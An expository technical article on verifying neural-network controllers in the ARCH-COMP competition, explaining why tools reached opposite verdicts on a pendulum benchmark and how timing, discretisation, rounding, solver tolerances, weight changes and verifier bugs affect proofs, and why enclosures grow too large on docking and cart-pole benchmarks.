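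## An inverted pendulum with two verdicts: what the proof assumes

A worst-case proof covers every allowed starting state, but only for the mathematical model the tool analysed. In the 2026 competition, two slightly different models of the same pendulum led to opposite verdicts.

The pendulum is a ball of mass m = 0.5 on a massless beam of length L = 0.5, and the controller applies a torque T to the beam. If θ is the angle from the upright position, gravity is g = 1 and there is no friction, then

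θ̈ = (g/L) sin θ + T/(mL²) = 2 sin θ + 8T.

The network updates the torque every 0.05 seconds. The pendulum starts at an angle θ between 1 and 1.175 radians, with an angular velocity between 0 and 0.2. From t = 0.5 to t = 1, θ must stay between 0 and 1. In the worst case, the pendulum starts out moving away from the upright, and the controller has ten control periods to reverse it and bring it 0.175 radians (10 degrees) closer to the upright than where it started.

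Sasaki and colleagues report that CROWN-Reach proved the requirement in 0.6 seconds, and that CORA and JuliaReach each proved it in 4.1 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, found a violation in 0.03 seconds. In its simulation from the upper corner of the starting set, the angle was still above 1 at t = 0.5.

### How both verdicts can be right

CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach hold the torque constant between updates, while immrax lets the network adjust it continuously. This difference can matter in a simpler system, ẋ = u with the controller u = −x, where x starts at 1 and must satisfy x ≤ 0.6 at t = 0.5.

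- If the controller holds u for 0.05 seconds, each period multiplies x by 0.95. After ten periods x is 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599, which meets the requirement.
- With continuous feedback, x is e^−0.5 = 0.607, which violates it.

The held command pushes harder because it depends on x at the start of the period, when x was larger. Something similar probably happens with the pendulum. As the ball approaches the upright, the network presumably reduces its push, and the hold delays each reduction.

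A shorter control period is therefore not always safer. In the simple system, a period of 0.01 seconds gives x = 0.605, a violation. As the pendulum's control period shrinks, its motion approaches the one immrax simulated, so running the same network on a faster processor could violate a requirement that holds at a period of 0.05 seconds.

The verdict also depends on the starting set. *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022) and *ARCH-COMP23 AINNCS* (Manzanas Lopez, 2023) give the same equations and requirement with starting angles up to 1.2. The organisers had lowered the limit to 1.175 by *ARCH-COMP24 AINNCS* (Manzanas Lopez, 2024).

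| Year | Largest starting angle | Feedback | Tools | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 1.2 | held | JuliaReach, NNV | violated |
| 2023 | 1.2 | held | CORA, JuliaReach | violated |
| 2024 | 1.175 | held | CORA | verified |
| 2026 | 1.175 | held | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach | verified |
| 2026 | 1.175 | continuous | immrax | violated |

If the controller stayed the same, a difference of 0.025 radians (1.4 degrees) was enough to change the verdict.

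In 2025, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues linked differing results on a second benchmark, attitude control of a rigid body, to immrax's different model. It is unclear from the 2026 report whether that disagreement is real, because the table lists immrax's result as a violation but the text describes the requirement as verified.

A set computation can allow for imperfect timing. If the next sample may come anywhere between 0.049 and 0.051 seconds, the algorithm can start the next period from every state in that part of the flowpipe. At a speed of 1 radian per second, this widens the range of angles by 0.002 radians per period. If the computer needs time to calculate a command, the algorithm can keep the old command as an extra state variable until the new one takes effect.

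### Euler steps

The competition also defines a discrete-time version of each benchmark, using the Euler formula

x(k + 1) = x(k) + f(x(k))·Δt.

Euler's method treats the speed as constant during each step. Suppose the pendulum starts in the upper corner, at θ = 1.175 with velocity 0.2, and accelerates at a constant −2.2 radians per second squared. Its true angle after half a second is exactly 1. Ten Euler steps of 0.05 seconds give 1.0275, so the discrete-time model shows a violation that does not occur. The error of 0.0275 is slightly larger than the change in starting angle that separated the verdicts in the table. If the requirement were an angle above 1.01 at that moment, the same error would lead to a false proof.

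Making the steps ten times shorter reduces the error to about 0.003 but requires ten times as many steps. An algorithm can also bound the error and include it in the set. If the acceleration never exceeds 5, the angle computed by Euler's method is off by at most 5·Δt²/2, or 0.006 radians, in each step. Adding this error interval to the set at each step makes the result valid for the true motion at the sampling times. The flowpipe methods in CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach work with the differential equations directly and also cover the times between samples.

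### Errors in the plant model

The usual way to allow for an inaccurate plant model is to add a disturbance w to the equations. In the path above, the torque term 8T must be about −4 to overcome gravity. If the true mass differs from the model's by 1 percent, the acceleration changes by about 0.04, which moves the pendulum by 0.005 radians in half a second. Adding a w between −0.04 and 0.04 to the equation for θ̈ would cover this error. The reachable set would grow, and each time step would add generators that order reduction must remove.

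The proof depends on how the tool treats the disturbance w. The competition's unicycle benchmark includes a disturbance of up to 0.0001 in the acceleration. JuliaReach models it as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover a disturbance that changes during the run.

A disturbance term helps only if its limits are realistic. In the 2020 cruise-control tests, adding a small drag term to the model changed the verdict in three cases. The pendulum model may have a much larger error. If its units are metres and seconds, its gravity is about a tenth of the Earth's, and correcting this would change the acceleration by around 15 radians per second squared. A disturbance large enough to cover that difference would make the reachable set useless.

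### Rounding

Computers round the result of almost every arithmetic operation. Rounding in the verifier can make its bounds slightly too tight, and rounding in the controller makes the running network compute a slightly different function from the one the verifier analysed.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point errors to invalidate proofs about image classifiers. They darkened an image until the verifier MIPVerify could only just prove that no small change to the pixels would alter the classification. They then applied tiny random changes to nearby images and found some, within the allowed range, that the running network classified differently. They also built a network for which CROWN, a verifier based on linear bounds, gave a wrong result.

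Outward rounding fixes the errors inside the verifier. The program rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, which takes some extra computation and makes the sets very slightly larger. JuliaReach uses interval arithmetic for the plant. VeriVITAL does not mention rounding or solver tolerances in its summary of NNV 3.0, and the CORA developers do not discuss them in their description of the tool for the 2026 competition.

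Outward rounding does not necessarily cover the running network's outputs. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when computed from left to right, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid neurons that compute such sums in a handwritten-digit classifier, where the result switches the network between normal and wrong behaviour. One version classified 98.11 percent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent in 32-bit arithmetic. Another version, run in PyTorch on a graphics processor, worked normally on batches of ten images and failed when it received them one at a time.

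Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. The verifiers included two based on zonotopes, but not NNV or CORA. None detected the switch that depended on precision or the hardest of the three switches that depended on the order of addition. Szász and colleagues also prove that interval arithmetic with outward rounding covers the running network's outputs if the order of operations is fixed and the verifier uses the same order and precision.

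If the order of addition is unknown, a standard bound on the rounding error can help. Suppose a neuron adds n products whose absolute values sum to S. In any order, the computed sum differs from the exact one by at most about n·ε·S, where ε is 6 × 10⁻⁸ for 32-bit arithmetic. For a neuron with 100 inputs and S = 10, this is 0.00006. For a hidden neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic, the bound is about 6, so the enclosure would contain both possible results. Including the bound adds one generator per neuron, even for stable neurons. The bound assumes that the software computes plain sums of products, but some fast methods for image networks do not.

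Rounding hardly matters for the pendulum, because a torque error of 0.0001 moves it by only 0.0001 radians in half a second. Rounding matters more for a controller that chooses between advisories.

Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative, since its rounding errors have a known limit. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) continues research on the problem.

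### Tolerances in linear programs

Star sets have a further source of numerical error, the linear-program solver, which typically accepts solutions that break an inequality by up to about 10⁻⁶ and also rounds its own arithmetic. If the solver returns a maximum input slightly below zero for a neuron whose true maximum is slightly above zero, the algorithm sets that neuron's output to zero and omits some reachable states.

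A program can check the solver's answer without solving the problem again. In the two-neuron example, the relaxed star has a maximum of y = α₃ + α₄ = 3. Three of its inequalities are enough to prove this limit:

In general, such a proof multiplies each inequality by some nonnegative number and adds the results, and solvers return suitable multipliers along with the maximum. The program can do the addition with outward rounding. If the multipliers are slightly off, a small multiple of some weight is left over, but the weight's known range limits the error this adds. The check requires one weighted sum per linear program. Zonotopes do not need it because their ranges come from a closed formula.

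Hybrid zonotopes require mixed-integer programs, which are harder to protect against floating-point error. Jia and Rinard note that exact and conservative solvers exist but are slow, and that nobody had applied them to neural networks as of 2020.

### Weights that change

Developers often quantise a network, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. Using 8 bits for values between −1 and 1 changes each weight by up to 0.004. If the developers know the new weights, they can verify the quantised network itself. Other changes are unknown in advance, such as an analog chip's errors in reproducing the weights.

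*ModelStar* (Zubair, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) gives each affected network weight an interval and includes it in the star set. Suppose a neuron multiplies its input x by 2 + 0.1δ, where δ ranges from −1 to 1. If x is 3, the output is 6 + 0.3δ, so δ becomes one more variable in the star. The result is exact if only one layer's weights vary, and an over-approximation if several layers' weights do.

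The exactness must depend on a fixed input, such as a single image. If the input is 3 + α, the output is

6 + 2α + 0.3δ + 0.1αδ.

A star with linear inequalities cannot represent the product αδ exactly, so it must enclose the last term in an interval. A polynomial zonotope could represent the product exactly. In a control loop the input is always a set, so the error from this enclosure would arise even if only one layer's weights varied. A layer that connects 64 neurons to 64 others has 4,096 weights, and giving each its own interval could add 4,096 variables to the star and enlarge every later linear program.

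Zubair and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers, where it verified up to 60 percent more images than earlier methods, but they did not test it on control loops. The intervals also have to be narrow to be useful, so the method can't cover some hardware faults. For example, flipping one particular bit of a 32-bit weight changes it from 0.5 to about 10³⁸, and the hardware has to detect faults like that.

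### Bugs in the tools

Enlarging the sets does not protect against a programming error. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) measured how often verifiers give false results in *SoundnessBench*. They trained 26 small networks to contain 206 hidden counterexamples, which are inputs that violate the requirement but that the usual search methods miss. Any tool that reports "verified" for one of these cases is wrong.

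Three tools returned false "verified" results: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each "verified" all nine cases in one of their two modes. Both use the auto_LiRPA library, which handled some average-pooling layers incorrectly until its developers fixed the error. On two vision transformers, Marabou returned false results in 90 and 100 percent of the cases, possibly because of a problem in how it used an external solver. No tool returned a false result on the fully connected ReLU networks, which are most like the controllers in this field. Kaulen and colleagues included a version of this test in the 2025 verification competition.

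NNV 3.0 passes all 833 of its automated tests, but the tests run only 48.6 percent of its code. Coverage is higher for the network code (86.2 percent) and the set code (88.9 percent). A verifier that writes out its proof for a separate program to check is a stronger safeguard, but Zhou and colleagues point out that the existing method for this works with only one verifier.

### How far agreement between tools helps

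Three tools reached the same verdict on the pendulum with different methods, which is the best evidence against a bug in the proof. CORA and JuliaReach use different kinds of sets and separate code. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds from auto_LiRPA with the plant library Flow\*. Unrelated errors in all three are unlikely to lead to the same false proof. Agreement is weaker evidence when tools share code, as α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT do.

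In the earlier competitions, CORA and JuliaReach both found violations when the starting angle could reach 1.2, so neither tool verifies every version of the problem.

Simulations offer another check. If a simulated trajectory leaves the computed reachable set by more than the simulation's numerical error, the tool or the model contains a mistake. The pendulum has only two uncertain starting values, so a dense grid of simulations can cover its starting set well. With more uncertain values, simulations can more easily miss a small region of violations.

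Neither check tests an assumption that all the tools share. CORA and CROWN-Reach also agreed on every vertical collision-avoidance case, but both assumed a fixed rule for the pilot's acceleration. The three pendulum proofs use the same equations and the same value for gravity, and all assume that the controller holds each control input for exactly 0.05 seconds. Testing these assumptions requires measurements on the real machine.

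## Spacecraft docking and a cart-pole: where the enclosures grow too large

The pendulum is one of 12 benchmarks in ARCH-COMP, the yearly friendly competition behind many of the results above. *ARCH-COMP21 Category Report* (Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2021) describes an early edition with three tools and seven benchmarks, in which the developers ran the tools on their own machines. This year's edition, the eighth, had four tools, all run on the same server with a 64-core processor and 995 GB of memory.

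Sasaki and colleagues call the verdicts essentially unchanged from 2025. The most notable change was that JuliaReach's proof for a double pendulum took 14 minutes instead of 40. The networks are still small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and verifiers can handle larger ones in isolation.

Some benchmarks have several controllers or starting conditions, so there are 23 cases in total. CROWN-Reach decided 21 of them, CORA 20, JuliaReach 15 and immrax 6 (with continuous feedback). No tool proved the requirement for spacecraft docking or the cart-pole on the full starting set.

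### NNV's last entry

NNV took part in 2025 but not in 2026. It decided 15 cases, eight of them on vertical collision avoidance. The results that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues give for the other seven, all from the same server, are:

| Case (2025) | NNV | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise control | 27 s | 3.1 s | 2.5 s | 0.6 s |
| Cart with rotating arm, ReLU | 25 s | 9.7 s | 2.8 s | 232 s |
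| Cart with rotating arm, tanh output | 64 s | 3.2 s | 7.5 s | 0.4 s |
| Cart with rotating arm, sigmoid | 118 s | 6.0 s | 5.3 s | 0.5 s |
| Single pendulum | 99 s | 3.8 s | 0.6 s | 11 s |
| Navigation, set-trained | 405 s | 2.0 s | 21 s | 5.2 s |
| Airplane (violated) | 36 s | 2.7 s | 5.6 s | 4.7 s |

NNV was the slowest tool in every case except the cart's ReLU controller, where it was nine times faster than JuliaReach. No splitting is reported for NNV on that controller, but it cut the starting set into 384 pieces for the sigmoid controller.

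NNV left eight cases undecided, including docking, the cart-pole and the quadrotor. Its developers attribute this to the conservativeness of their approach, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because one of the eight, a double pendulum, violates its requirement. JuliaReach found the violation in 0.8 seconds by starting from the highest value of every variable.

### Docking

In the docking benchmark, one spacecraft approaches another in orbit. With the target at the origin, the position (s_x, s_y) obeys

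s̈_x = 3n²s_x + 2nṡ_y + u₁/12,  s̈_y = −2nṡ_x + u₂/12,

where n = 0.001027 radians per second is the orbital rate and 12 is the mass in kilograms. These equations are linear. Once a second, a network with two hidden layers of 256 tanh neurons sets the thrusts u₁ and u₂. For 40 seconds, the spacecraft must obey a speed limit that falls as it gets closer:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 2n · distance.

Each position coordinate starts between 70 and 106 metres, and each velocity component between −0.28 and 0.28 m/s.

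CORA ran for 95 seconds without proving or disproving the requirement because its enclosure grew too large, even though its simulated paths looked stable. Since the plant is linear, nearly all of the error must come from the network analysis and order reduction. JuliaReach proved the requirement in seven seconds, but only for velocities between −0.14 and 0.14 m/s.

At the corner of the starting set nearest the target, 99 metres away, the speed limit is 0.403 m/s, only just above the highest starting speed of 0.396 m/s. A spacecraft that coasts straight towards the target from that corner breaks the limit after about 11 seconds, so a proof has to account for the controller's braking. Halving the velocity range lowers the highest starting speed to 0.198 m/s and makes the margin 28 times larger. This makes JuliaReach's reduced set much farther from the limit as well as smaller, so its success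 does not show that cutting the full set into boxes of the same size would work.

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit, the only requirement of its kind in the competition. This does not explain CORA's result, because an enclosure's growth does not depend on the requirement checked afterwards. A verifier could also replace the limit with linear conditions. Measuring the velocity in 32 evenly spaced directions underestimates the speed by at most 0.5 percent, or 0.002 m/s here, and the position's component along the diagonal never exceeds the distance, so 32 linear programs per set would be enough. The loss is less than a third of the initial margin, so the size of the enclosure is probably the bigger obstacle.

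### How small errors build up

A simple model of the enclosure's width w explains why a long run is harder to verify than a short one. Suppose each control period multiplies the width by a factor a and adds a new error e:

w(k+1) = a·w(k) + e.

After k periods, the width is

w(k) = aᵏ·w(0) + e·(aᵏ − 1)/(a − 1).

The second term is the total added error. For a = 1 it is simply k·e.

| a | Added error after 50 steps | Added error after 500 steps |
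| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.98 | 32e | 50e |
| 1 | 50e | 500e |
| 1.01 | 64e | 14,400e |
| 1.115 | 2,000e | 4 × 10²⁴e |

At 50 steps, the first three rows differ little. At 500 steps, a factor of 1.01 gives almost 300 times as much error as a factor of 0.98. In a system with several variables, the factor a becomes a matrix, but the effect is the same.

### The cart-pole

The cart-pole is a cart that must balance a pole upright. Its controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the requirement covers ten seconds, so the analysis covers 500 control steps. The cart starts within 0.1 metres of the middle of its rail, with the pole within 0.1 radians of upright. Between seconds 8 and 10, the position, angle and angular velocity must each be within 0.001 of zero.

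The range of positions must therefore shrink from 0.2 to 0.002 metres in 400 periods, an average of at least 1.1 percent per period. If the loop shrinks it by 2 percent per period, the table's first row applies, and e must stay below about 0.00004 metres.

The analysis may also have a larger a than the real loop. With the benchmark's mass, length and friction, a small lean of an uncontrolled pole grows by a factor of about 1.115 per period. If the analysis treats the command as independent of the state (dependency loss), the controller's corrections no longer reduce the width, and a rises to about 1.115. The last row of the table shows the result. Sasaki and colleagues likewise suggest that frequent control steps make the enclosures too loose.

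CORA succeeded only after its developers cut the radius of the starting set to 40 percent in every dimension, which leaves 2.6 percent of the volume. The proof took 227 seconds. Covering the full set would take 3⁴ = 81 boxes of this size, or about five hours of proofs run one after another at 227 seconds each. It is unclear whether the proof would work for the boxes away from the centre. CROWN-Reach returned "unknown" after six seconds on a case it lists as "Balancing", which appears to be the cart-pole.

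### Why a smaller starting set can decide the outcome

In practice e shrinks with the set, roughly as the square of the width for smooth functions. For example, if a = 0.98 and e = 0.2w², the new error is smaller than the 2 percent shrinkage only when w is below 0.1. A set that starts with width 0.08 shrinks towards zero, while one that starts with width 0.2 grows slowly at first, passes 1 after 32 steps and reaches 270 after 40.

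This threshold would explain why CORA succeeded on the cart-pole, and JuliaReach on docking, with sets only moderately smaller than the full ones. It also means that a tool can fail badly on a stable loop.

The quadrotor's altitude must settle into a band 0.12 wide within 50 control periods. This example shows that the thresholds of different tools can differ widely.

| | Docking | Cart-pole | Quadrotor |
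| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State variables | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Passes through the loop | 40 | 500 | 50 |
| CORA | unknown | proved with radii cut to 40% | proved in 33 s |
| CROWN-Reach | no result | unknown | proved in 3,466 s with 1,024 subsets |
| JuliaReach | proved with half the velocity range | no result | proved with ranges cut to 1% |
| NNV (2025) | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The quadrotor has six uncertain starting variables, so covering its full starting set would take 100⁶ (one trillion) boxes of the size JuliaReach used.

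The docking controller uses tanh neurons and the quadrotor controller uses sigmoid neurons, so neither is a ReLU network. Sasaki and colleagues do not state which activation function the cart-pole controller uses. Exact splitting could remove the network's share of e only for a ReLU controller. The rest of the model applies to any controller, because a depends on the closed loop and on how well the analysis preserves the link between state and command.

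### Reducing the growth, the error or the steps

Three quantities determine the final width, and most remedies act mainly on one of them.

Preserving the link between state and command lowers *a*, as does using a set shape that can rotate with the plant. Developers can also design a controller that damps disturbances more strongly. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) combines the docking plant with a new controller, which adds a small neural correction to a linear controller, and bounds how strongly the loop amplifies a thrust disturbance. Because this bound describes the loop itself, it could show in advance whether a long analysis could succeed.

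Splitting the starting set lowers e. In the model with e = 0.2w², splitting only has to bring every piece below the threshold, after which the closed loop shrinks the pieces without further splitting. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) also splits sets partway through a run. With 96 pieces in each case, the final sets were 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume than with splitting only at the start, and the computation took 15 to 25 percent longer.

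A different kind of controller can eliminate the network's share of e. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) train controllers that divide the state space into cells and give one fixed command in each. The verifier splits its boxes along the cell boundaries, so the command in each box is known exactly. When a proof fails, their algorithm changes the commands in the cells responsible and attempts the proof again.

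They certified three such controllers for docking over more than 850 steps, from a starting region that contains the competition's. Each took 15 to 65 minutes. One needed no repair, one needed changes in five cells, and the third, which had been unsafe in about a quarter of simulated runs, needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001 percent of the total. A long horizon therefore does not by itself prevent certification if e is small enough. The competition's own tanh controller remains unverified, although it stayed safe in all their simulations from the same region.

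The number of steps is the hardest of the three to change. Doubling the control period halves the number of passes, but it also changes the controller's behaviour and gives an unstable pole twice as long to fall between corrections. An analysis can stop early if the set at one step lies inside the set at the step before, because no later step can then leave it. In a cruise-control example with two state variables, all of Kresse and colleagues' runs reached this point within 200 steps, which proved safety for unlimited time. On the cart-pole, stopping at eight seconds would save only the last 100 of the 500 passes.

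### Linear bounds against sets

CORA pushes a set forward through the network layer by layer, while CROWN-Reach starts at the output and substitutes linear bounds backwards, much as DeepPoly does. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* explains that this often gives tighter bounds than pushing linear functions forwards, because a backward pass takes the later layers into account when it relaxes each neuron. For an upper bound, for example, it can use a neuron's upper line where later layers multiply the neuron's output by a positive number and its lower line where they multiply it by a negative one.

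Neither CORA nor CROWN-Reach was clearly better in the competition. Outside vertical collision avoidance, both proved the requirement in ten cases, and each was faster in five. CROWN-Reach also proved the requirement for a double pendulum, using 225 subsets and taking 67 seconds, while CORA's result was "unknown". The largest difference in speed was on the quadrotor, where CORA was faster.

CROWN-Reach's long run time on the quadrotor may be due more to the plant analysis than to the linear bounds. If all 64 cores were busy throughout, each of CROWN-Reach's 1,024 subsets took about 3.6 minutes on one core, several times longer than CORA needed for the whole set. The network has only 192 hidden neurons, so most of that time probably went into Taylor models with 12 variables. CROWN-Reach can speed up its linear bounds on a graphics processor, but the server's published specification does not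 list one.

To bound the states over many steps, a tool can put a new box around them after each step, as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes, or it can keep bounding them with linear functions of the starting state, which links the steps. Akinwande and colleagues' tool, CLIPPER, uses boxes by default and switches to the linked bounds at steps where the proof fails.

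CLIPPER was compared with other tools on versions of 12 competition cases discretized with Euler's method. The requirement appears to hold in eight of these cases. CLIPPER proved six, CORA five and immrax three, while a modified version of CROWN-Reach proved one. No tool proved docking or the quadrotor, and the cart-pole was not included. CLIPPER and CROWN-Reach both rely on linear bounds, yet of these four tools they proved the most and the fewest cases. In the competition itself, CROWN-Reach proved seven of the same eight cases with the original differential equations, so its poor result here probably comes from the modification or the settings rather than from the use of linear bounds.
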